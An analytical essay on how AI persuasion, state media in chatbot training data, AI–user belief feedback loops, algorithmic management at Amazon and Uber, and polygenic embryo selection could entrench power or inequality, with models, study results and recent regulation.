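A government that campaigns alone reaches 70% support, but it has to keep campaigning to stay there. If it stops, support drops below half after eleven months. Real opinions may fall back sooner. In this example, about 35% of a change would remain after ten months, compared with 14% in the 2026 follow-up.

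Better persuasion helps the government far less when both sides have it. Tripling the effect of both campaigns raises support for the government only from 47% to 49%. Censoring the rival helps much more, even if the government's chatbot gets no better. If a rival wins over 10% of the government's supporters each month, the government must win over 12% of its opponents each month to keep half the population on its side. With no rival, it needs to win over only 2%.

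Even lasting majority support may do little to protect a ruler from coups by insiders, so propaganda could keep support at 70% for years and still leave much of the exit rate unchanged.

### When a rival gives up

The model above fixes how hard each side campaigns. In *Polarization by Design* (2025), Nadav Kunievsky of the University of Chicago instead works out what leaders would choose. In this model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies but can carry out only the one that has majority support. Its preferred policy may change between periods as circumstances change. The elite can move the share of people who support the first policy from *p* to *p*′ at a cost *c*(*p*′ − *p*), and each further point costs more than the last. Getting its preferred policy is worth *H*.

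A single elite does best by either leaving opinion alone or pushing it towards an even split. Suppose 90% of people support a war and the elite later decides to make peace. It would have to move opinion by 40 points. If people were almost evenly split, a tiny push would be enough. Kunievsky calls this tendency the "polarization pull" and proves that opinion moves towards an even split faster when persuasion is cheaper. An even split entrenches the elite's ability to get what it wants, while making individual policies easier to reverse.

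"Polarization" here means only that people are evenly divided, and it doesn't measure how much they dislike each other. Kunievsky leaves out the damage division can do, including political violence. A real elite that feared such violence might prefer more agreement.

Competition changes the elite's choice. Suppose two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. An even split is now risky, because the next ruler can reverse it cheaply. Let Δ be the furthest a rival would be willing to move opinion to get its way, so that

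*c*(Δ) = *H*.

If the majority exceeds 50% by at least Δ, the rival would spend at least as much overturning it as they would gain. Kunievsky calls the points ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ "semi-lock" positions. A ruler who moves opinion to one of these points can leave office knowing that their successor won't gain by reversing the majority.

Kunievsky's numerical examples use the cost *kx*² for moving opinion by a share *x*. In that case, Δ = √(*H*/*k*). If *H* is 1, different values of *k* give the following results:

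| Value of *k* | Cost of moving opinion by 10 points, as a share of *H* | Support at which the rival gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 60% |
| 25 | 25% | 70% |
| 6.25 | 6.25% | 90% |
| 4 | 4% | 100% |
| Below 4 | Below 4% | Never |

As persuasion gets cheaper, a ruler first seeks a larger majority, because a small one no longer deters the rival. Once persuasion is cheap enough, even unanimous support is not safe. Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest follow this pattern. Large majorities can persist when persuasion is expensive, because neither side finds it worth changing them. If persuasion is cheap for both sides, neither can deter the other and opinion moves towards an even split.

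This suggests that AI persuasion might make a policy harder to entrench if both sides can use it. But Kunievsky assumes that both elites face the same costs. Suppose instead that *k* is 4 for the government and 100 for its rival. Raising support from 50% to 60% would cost the government 4% of *H*, while reversing the change would cost the rival all of *H*, so the government could secure its majority at little cost.

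Such an imbalance could arise even if both sides could buy the same chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying AI can decide which positions their models will argue for. Power could then pass to the suppliers, or to a government that can give them orders. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

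Two other assumptions limit what we can learn from the model about dictatorship. In the model, the elites always take turns in power, so a ruler can protect a policy but can't avoid leaving office. Opinion also stays where the last ruler left it, but in the experiments it drifted back. With drift, a majority that was safe this year could become vulnerable next year unless somebody kept paying to maintain it.

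### State media in the training data

A government might also change where opinion settles when nobody is campaigning (*b* in the drift model), for example by influencing the text chatbots learn from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers then publish.

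Researchers compared state-scripted articles and material from an official news app with CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state material, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

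Companies don't publish exactly what they train on, so the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later reported that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

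Waight and colleagues tested whether scripted news changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other state-controlled news about similar subjects had a weaker effect.

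The commercial model GPT-3.5 also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, commercial models described governments more favourably in the local language where the state had more control over the media. This pattern could partly reflect other differences between what people write in each language. Waight and colleagues accept that no single result is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together.

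The researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional. It may matter most for people in smaller autocracies who use foreign chatbots, because a government like China's can regulate its own country's chatbots directly. It also costs governments little, since AI companies collect the text and pay to run the conversations. But the tests only measured the effect on what models write, and the effect on readers' opinions could be much smaller.

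In the drift model, raising *b* from 40% to 50% would give a government with no rival the support of half the population without a campaign. If a rival won over 10% of the government's supporters each month, the government would still need to win over 10% of its opponents each month to keep that half, compared with 12% when *b* is 40%. A favourable slant in chatbots would therefore help a government most where people hear few competing messages.

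### Feedback without a propagandist

Beliefs might also become entrenched without anyone trying to spread them. A language model learns from what people write, people learn from the model, and the next model learns from what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this feedback loop could make whole populations confident in false beliefs. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge, which is narrower than the lock-in of a society's long-run future.

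In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user gathers imperfect evidence and also consults the AI, which has formed its own estimate from what the users believe. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again when it comes back to them. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies the repeated confidence by

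(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

If this number is above 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early mistakes are never corrected and everyone becomes increasingly sure of a wrong answer. If it is below 1, the evidence eventually corrects the mistakes. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in each direction are enough to reach the threshold, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

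The alarming implication for a chatbot with millions of users depends on the AI becoming more confident with every extra user who agrees. If the AI instead averages users' confidence, so that *λ*₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes *λ*₂ > 1, meaning that people must trust the AI's view more than their own. Some people might, but this is a much stronger requirement. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

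They then simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, and a supposed expert that got its beliefs from the agents. The agents discussed four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, they converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but language models may agree with a supposed expert more readily than people do. The agents also received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

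The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When they tracked the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

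Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. Something else may have changed when the new versions arrived. People can also write about a narrower range of ideas without changing their beliefs, for example because they have started using the chatbot mainly for work. A randomised trial that varied what the chatbot told people would be more informative, and AI companies are in the best position to run one.

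If the loop is real, it could harden opposition to a government as easily as support for one, depending on which view was more common at the start. A government that dominated the training text might be able to shift that starting point in its favour, and the loop could then preserve the slant without further spending on propaganda. This combination is still a conjecture, because Waight and colleagues studied how state media affect models, and Qiu and colleagues did not include a state in their study.

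## Algorithmic management of labour: warehouses and ride-hailing

Algorithmic management uses software to help employers control workers, whereas censorship and propaganda help governments control citizens. It could entrench a bad society even in a democracy, if most people ended up working under constant surveillance for the lowest pay they would accept and lost the power to change the laws that allowed it.

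For that to happen, monitoring and individually set pay would first have to weaken workers' bargaining position and make it harder for them to form unions. Without strong unions, workers would lose political influence, and governments would then weaken labour law or let it fall out of date. Amazon's warehouses and Uber's app provide good evidence of how the software works and some evidence about pay. The later steps are mostly inference.

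### Scanners and rates in Amazon's warehouses

The most detailed account of Amazon's warehouse system is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on an 18-month inquiry by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. The staff conducted 135 interviews and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers and 285 documents from Amazon.

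Many Amazon workers scan each item they store, pick or pack. Software uses the scans to calculate how many items they handle an hour and how many seconds pass between scans. Managers compare these numbers with targets from Amazon's corporate systems. Workers reported targets of up to 350 items an hour for storing goods and 450 for picking them. One worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans over a whole shift, and pauses to stretch, use the toilet or deal with a broken machine counted towards the average.

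At several warehouses, software also directs junior managers by listing the audits they must carry out each day, which focus on the slowest workers. Amazon told the committee that each week it compares workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says this happens very rarely.

Managers can also discipline workers for time when they aren't scanning. An internal Amazon spreadsheet records that a man received a written warning in December 2023 for unexplained idle time. He had been idle for 48 minutes and said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes and warned him about the other 34.

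Because Amazon ranks workers against one another, some workers are always in the slowest 5%, however fast the whole group works. If they speed up to escape the bottom group, others take their place and have to speed up too. This amplifying loop can't run forever, because people tire and get injured. A rule Amazon had in 2020 also limited the loop by singling out only workers in the bottom 5% who worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee's staff didn't know whether that rule still applied.

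Amazon denies having fixed quotas, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called the report partisan and full of hearsay. The staff did rely heavily on workers who came forward, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to do so. Their accounts can't show how often Amazon warns or dismisses people for being slow. But the 5% rule and the warning about toilet breaks come from Amazon's own letters and records.

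### Offers and pay on Uber

Uber's drivers have no hourly target, so the company controls them mainly through pay and the supply of trips. The app offers them one trip at a time, and Uber can use data on which trips they accept or decline when making later offers.

In Britain, Uber used to base fares on distance and time and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and across the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

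In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues at Oxford University examined how Uber drivers' pay changed, using data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used data-protection law to get their records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
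|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures allow for inflation but not for fuel, insurance and other costs drivers pay. They imply that the share of logged-in time spent driving to or carrying passengers fell from about 60% to 53%. Most of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, not from lower pay for driving. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that waiting counts as working time. Uber still doesn't pay for it, so having more drivers waiting costs the company very little.

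Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. The amount Uber kept after paying drivers rose from £8.47 per hour spent on trips in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. Among the 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

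Dynamic pricing may not have caused all of this. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently recruited many more people, which would lengthen everyone's wait even without the new pricing. Drivers may also have spent some of their waiting time working for a rival app, which Uber's records wouldn't show. The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in Britain, volunteered for the study and may have done so because they already had complaints. Binns and colleagues accept that they can't separate the new pricing's effect on pay from the effects of other changes at the time.

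### How common are these tools?

Amazon and Uber are unusually advanced users of software that many employers now have in some form. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for a study published in 2025. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

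These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. It covers 15 kinds of tool, including ordinary scheduling software, and the tools don't have to involve AI. Only 14% of managers across all the countries reported tools for punishing poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. But in the United States, more than three-quarters of managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 kinds.

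### Why better monitoring can lower pay

In 1984 the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published a model of why an employer who can't watch everyone may pay more than workers could get elsewhere. If workers would lose nothing by being fired, the threat of dismissal wouldn't stop them from shirking. The extra pay gives them something to lose. It is a worker rent, the part of a job's value above what the worker could get elsewhere.

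Let *e* be the yearly cost of effort to the worker, in money, and let *J* be how much better off the worker is with the job than without it. Employers catch and fire shirkers at a rate of *q* a year. Shirking saves the worker *e* a year but brings an expected yearly loss of *qJ*, so the worker will make the effort only if *qJ* is at least *e*, or

*J* ≥ *e*/*q*.

The employer has to provide this value through yearly pay. Workers discount future income at a rate *r* and lose or leave their jobs for other reasons at a rate *b*. To make the job worth *J* more than being without it, the employer must therefore pay an extra (*r* + *b*)*J* a year, on top of the worker's outside option and the cost of effort. The smallest rent that prevents shirking is

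rent = (*r* + *b*)*e*/*q*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that effort costs the worker £10,000 a year and *r* + *b* is 0.2. If *q* is 0.5, a shirker lasts two years on average before being caught, and the employer must pay a rent of £4,000 a year. If scanners raise *q* to 5, a shirker lasts about ten weeks and the rent falls to £400. The amount a worker would lose if fired, *J*, falls from £20,000 to £2,000.

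If constant monitoring drives so many people to leave that *r* + *b* rises from 0.2 to 1, the rent goes back up to £2,000. An employer might also use the scanners to demand a faster pace, which raises *e*. In the model, pay must then rise to cover the extra effort, or people will leave. Some workers also gain in the model, because lower pay makes it profitable to hire more people, which reduces unemployment.

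Neither the Senate inquiry nor the Oxford study tests the model's main prediction. The Senate staff didn't compare pay in closely and loosely monitored warehouses, and Uber pays by the trip, so its drivers can't collect a wage while shirking.

### Pay set for each worker

Payment by the trip removes the reason for this rent, but drivers can still earn more than the least they would accept. Suppose three drivers would accept the same trip for £6, £8 and £10. A company that needs all three and must pay them equally has to offer £10 each, or £30 in total. If it knows what each will accept, it can pay £24 instead. All three still work, but they gain little from it. Setting pay individually can therefore remove gains that workers would keep under closer monitoring alone. A warehouse that pays by the hour is less able to do this, because it still needs to pay enough to deter shirking.

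The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay already works this way, by "continually probing what rates workers will accept". The chief executive's remark to investors suggests that Uber wants to tailor its offers, but Binns and colleagues didn't test whether two drivers would get different offers for the same trip.

One of their results suggests that pay still depended much more on the trip than on the driver. They trained a statistical model on features of trips in 2023, such as distance and time of day, and it explained about 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. This doesn't rule out offers tailored to individual drivers, because long trips pay so much more than short ones that a 10% difference in pay between two drivers could easily fall within the unexplained 11%.

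The researchers used the same method to test whether drivers' experience had lost its value. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2024 pay worse than guessing the average, which fits drivers' complaints that they no longer know what a trip will pay. But a model trained on 2019 trips explained about 83% of the variation, so past experience may have kept more of its value than the researchers suggest.

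### From weaker bargaining to weaker labour law

Uber has made it harder for drivers to bargain over its commission by withholding information about it. After it introduced dynamic pricing, it removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. In December 2024 it began to show drivers its average weekly share, but not its share of each fare. A large pool of waiting drivers further weakens each driver's position, since another driver will probably take any trip they refuse.

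The effect on unions is less clear. An employer could use messages and location records to predict who is likely to join one, and European lawmakers have banned such predictions on labour platforms. App drivers also have no shared workplace where they would meet. Yet close monitoring gives workers a common grievance. The Senate staff say that concerns about unsafe conditions helped start organising campaigns at Amazon warehouses in New York, Kentucky, Florida, Alabama and Missouri. Under Uber's old fixed commission, drivers earned more when passengers paid more. Binns and colleagues argue that drivers have more reason to side with passengers against the company now that fares and pay vary separately.

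In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, close monitoring could also make organising either more or less likely. In the example, a worker fired for organising would lose £20,000 under loose supervision but only £2,000 under close monitoring, so the threat of dismissal is weaker. But someone with so little to lose may find it easier to leave than to spend months building a union.

Workers' ability to organise depends on politics as well as on what employers can monitor. In California, for example, drivers for certain gig companies have had the legal right to form organisations and bargain through representatives since January 2026, according to Satenberg's *California Legislative Update For Employers*.

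Weaker unions could plausibly lose political influence, and labour law could weaken as a result, because unions campaign for these laws and help workers enforce them. But neither the warehouse inquiry nor the Uber study measures those effects, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have recently been adding rules on algorithms. A little evidence suggests that workers' resistance slows the spread of the software. In the OECD survey, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers in the European countries and Japan gave for not adopting it. In the United States, the second most common reason was a lack of skills.

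Suppose the whole chain does form a loop, in which lost bargaining power weakens unions, weaker unions have less political influence, less influence leads to weaker law, and weaker law reduces bargaining power again. If *g* is the share of the original loss that returns after one trip around the loop, the total loss is 1/(1 − *g*) times the original, as long as *g* is below 1. The effects of the four links multiply, so *g* falls quickly when each link passes on less of the change. If each passes on half, *g* is 1/16 and the loop makes the original loss only 7% larger. If each passes on 90%, the total is almost three times the original. Nobody has measured these links well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

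### Why workers might resist or benefit

Software that makes shirking harder doesn't always make a job worse. It can warn that a driver is tired or assign shifts more consistently than a supervisor with favourites. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools improved the quality of their decisions. But almost two-thirds of those using them reported at least one concern, and 27% thought the tools didn't adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. The respondents were managers, so the survey doesn't measure how workers fared.

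The Senate committee found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon replied to the committee's report that its injury rates had fallen over five years while its deliveries became faster. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that a faster pace of work is safe, because a company can also speed up deliveries by keeping goods closer to customers.

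During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements and gave them more time off. An internal study, Project Soteria, found that both policies lowered the risk of injury, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. The researchers asked Amazon to make the changes permanent, but managers refused because of the possible effect on productivity. The study suggests that punishing slow workers makes the warehouses more dangerous, though the scanners may be useful for spotting hazards.

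Better scheduling could help drivers too. Some drivers in the Oxford study suggested that Uber tell them which hours to work, so that fewer of them would wait around for trips. Demand is predictable enough to make this possible, but Uber has little reason to do it while waiting costs the company almost nothing. This suggests that the problem is less the software than who pays for the time drivers spend waiting.

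A tight labour market gives workers more power even under close monitoring. So far the model has taken the worker's outside option as given. Suppose instead that people without a job find a similar one at a rate of *a* a year. To deter shirking, pay must then exceed income without a job and the cost of effort by

(*r* + *b* + *a*)*e*/*q*.

With the same invented numbers and *q* at 5, this extra pay is £2,400 a year if people take a year on average to find a new job, and £8,400 if they take three months. Dismissal is less frightening when another job is easy to find, so employers must pay more to make the current one worth keeping.

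Competition between apps works in a similar way. If the driver who would accept £6 can get £9 from a rival app, Uber has to offer at least about £9. In response to the Oxford study, Uber said that thousands of drivers "continue to make the positive choice" to work with it, as GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm* reports. That choice somewhat limits how badly Uber can treat them. The limit is weak if rival apps also have long queues of waiting drivers, or if a driver has borrowed money for a car and needs the next trip whatever it pays.

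### European limits

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the broadest attempt to restrain these tools in app-based work. It treats people as employees when a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise (Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Employees normally have rights to a minimum wage, sick pay and paid leave that the self-employed lack.

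Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), which calls on governments to act, summarises the rules on software. Platforms may not let an algorithm fire people, monitor their private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union. They must explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers, and consult workers' representatives before making major changes. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* adds that workers can ask a human to review important decisions.

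Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Spain had already introduced a presumption of employment for platform workers in 2021, and Belgium in 2023, as Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes.

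The European Commission can now start proceedings against the late countries and eventually ask the EU's highest court to fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a separate directive on whistle-blowers. New national laws might also leave some workers worse off. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive as a Trojan horse to reduce protection in other jobs. Her warning is about one country, but the last step towards entrenchment would require this kind of legal change.

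The directive covers platforms such as Uber and wouldn't normally protect someone in an Amazon warehouse. In France, data-protection law has been the main limit on Amazon's scanners. French supervisors could see the time of each scan and the number of items a worker had scanned in the last hour, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. In December 2023 France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million. It objected in particular to three measurements, which flagged scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and shorter periods of inactivity around breaks.

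France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025 and ruled that all three measurements were lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. The court accepted that the 1.25-second signal was meant to catch handling errors and didn't force anyone to work faster. But it agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had no good reason to keep every worker's indicators for 31 days. An employer in France may therefore measure idle time by scanner if it can justify how long it keeps the results.

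### California's law on automated firing

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must check the decision against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it used such a system. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to decide what it means.

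Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported that he agreed employers could misuse the technology but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools. The earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and it protected independent contractors. The version he signed covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. It therefore does not protect an Uber driver who works as a contractor when the app deactivates their account.

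Warehouse employees do get protection, but it may change little in practice. The law requires a person to check the software's output but doesn't limit how fast people have to work. In the toilet-break case, a manager had already spoken to the worker, checked that the toilet was open and decided which minutes to excuse, so the new law would probably have allowed the warning.

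## Cognitive enhancement: embryo selection and unequal access to strong AI

Software can weaken workers' bargaining power, and workers could also fall behind if richer people buy advantages that others can't afford. If well-off parents can buy cognitive ability for their children, and that ability raises their earnings and passes to the grandchildren, each generation of rich children may start further ahead. It would then be harder for people to leave the class they were born into, even in a democracy where nobody had planned this.

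Cognitive enhancement can entrench inequality only if it works, richer families buy much more of it than others, and the advantage outlasts the person who received it. Embryo selection is a good test case because companies already sell it and fairly simple statistics predict the size of the gain. AI plays a modest part in it so far. Software analyzes the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people to find which genetic variants go with higher test results. Strong AI models may matter more as enhancements that people use directly.

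### How embryo selection works

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a woman takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once. Doctors collect the eggs, fertilise them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for abnormal chromosomes and single-gene diseases. Cheaper DNA analysis now lets clinics examine many genes together, as the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* explains.

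Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score is a prediction based on their combined effects. Researchers estimate how strongly each variant correlates with test results in a large group of people. To score an embryo, they multiply its number of copies of each variant by the variant's estimated effect and add up the results. If an embryo has two copies of a variant worth 0.1 points per copy and one copy of a variant worth −0.2 points, the two variants cancel out.

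Let *R*² be the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 15√*R*² across the population. Embryos from the same couple vary less, because they have only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. Their predictions therefore have a standard deviation of 15√(*R*²/2). The highest of several embryos will typically beat their average by *i* of these standard deviations, where *i*, the selection intensity, is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The expected gain is

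gain = *i* × √(*R*²/2) × 15.

| Share of variation predicted (*R*²) | Gain from the best of five embryos (IQ points) | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The gain grows with the square root of the share of variation the score predicts, so doubling the gain requires a score that predicts four times as much. Extra embryos help even less. Choosing from 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten, according to *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019).

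The formula gives too high an estimate if *R*² comes from comparing unrelated people. Parents with variants linked to education may also give their children a home with more books, so the score partly measures the home. Siblings share that home, so this part of the score can't help parents choose between embryos. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that genetically similar people tend to live in the same regions and share economic circumstances, and the effects of these can also look genetic.

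### Estimates and sales claims

The first prominent estimate was high. According to Interweave Consulting's *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) put the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that siblings' genetic potential has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the score captures all of this variation, which means an *R*² of 50% in the formula.

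Karavani and colleagues used an existing score that predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ in a group of young Greek men. They simulated embryos by combining the DNA of randomly paired people from this group. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five gained about 2.5.

Scores have improved since then. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports that a newer score predicts 12% of the variation in general cognitive ability at age 25. But that figure doesn't measure how well the score distinguishes siblings, such as embryos from the same parents. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an *R*² of 4.9% for polygenic IQ scores tested within families and estimates that an ideal score of this kind could reach only 14%. That would limit the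 gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 6 IQ points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

Companies claim larger gains. Herasight entered the market in 2025 with a predictor said to add 6 to 9 points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Gaining 9 points would require an *R*² of about 30% with ten embryos, or 21% with twenty. In September 2026 a rival, Nucleus Genomics, advertised a gap of 14.3 points between the top and bottom of ten embryos. The top embryo's advantage over an average one is only half that, about 7 points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

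Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. With that value, the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five, almost exactly the company's numbers. So Nucleus and its critics mostly agree about how selection works and disagree about the value of *R*².

The 19% includes an adjustment for the reliability of the test, a set of verbal and numerical questions in the research database UK Biobank. People's results vary from day to day, which makes any score look worse at predicting underlying ability than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the variation in results reflects lasting differences. A score that predicts 11.4% of the variation in results would then predict 19% of the variation in ability. The adjustment is reasonable in principle because parents care about ability rather than one test result, and it may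 explain part of the gap between 19% and The Infinitesimal's 14%. But it makes the claim depend on an estimate of the test's reliability.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify which embryo will be smartest. The company said it would appeal. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) still listed intelligence among Nucleus's predictions in December.

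The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body for US fertility doctors, is even more sceptical. ASRM (2025) advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening yet, even for disease, because the predictions are too uncertain. Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), puts selecting nonmedical traits outside reproductive medicine.

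### What a family actually gets

An average gain of a few IQ points guarantees little for any one child. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that would predict 15% of the variation in IQ, much more than the one they had. With average parents and ten embryos, the chosen child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but a one-in-four chance of scoring below 100.

They also checked a height score in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and shorter than the siblings' average in five. Height scores were far more accurate than IQ scores at the time, so parents choosing by IQ score would have been wrong more often.

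Most patients don't have ten good embryos. The median cycle produces about five, and the share with the wrong number of chromosomes rises from 35% when the woman is 35 to 60% when she is 40. Some embryos don't survive freezing, and others fail to implant or miscarry, so the parents may end up with their second or third choice. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* allowed for these losses in two groups of real patients and found that the best score of 2016 gave a gain of only 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other. *PEStimate*, a recent paper on screening embryos for disease, found that earlier models overstated the benefits because they ignored failed implantation.

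Parents who select embryos for several traits at once can expect a smaller gain in each. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits whose genetic scores are equally accurate, the expected gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. Selecting only for IQ avoids this loss but may have unwanted effects, since genetic variants associated with higher IQ also tend to be associated with higher risks of autism and anorexia.

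### Price and uptake

Nucleus launched its embryo service in 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. IVF itself often costs more than $10,000 a cycle in the United States. Many middle-class families could afford the test but not repeated IVF cycles.

Besides paying for embryo selection, a fertile couple would have to conceive through hormone injections and a medical procedure instead of sex, for an uncertain gain of a few IQ points. IVF accounts for only a few per cent of American births, and Branwen doubted that embryo selection would ever spread beyond about 10% of the population. The share of IVF parents who choose embryos by predicted intelligence is unknown, but it must be small.

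Ancestry also affects who benefits. Polygenic scores are less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people who supplied the data, and Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry. A black couple could pay the same price as a white couple and get a less accurate prediction. If the scores improved only for white families, selection could add to racial inequality as well as class inequality.

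Laws on embryo selection also differ between countries. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed them in 2019, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only where there was a high risk of serious disease, China and Israel did not permit selection for traits, and the United States had no such restrictions.

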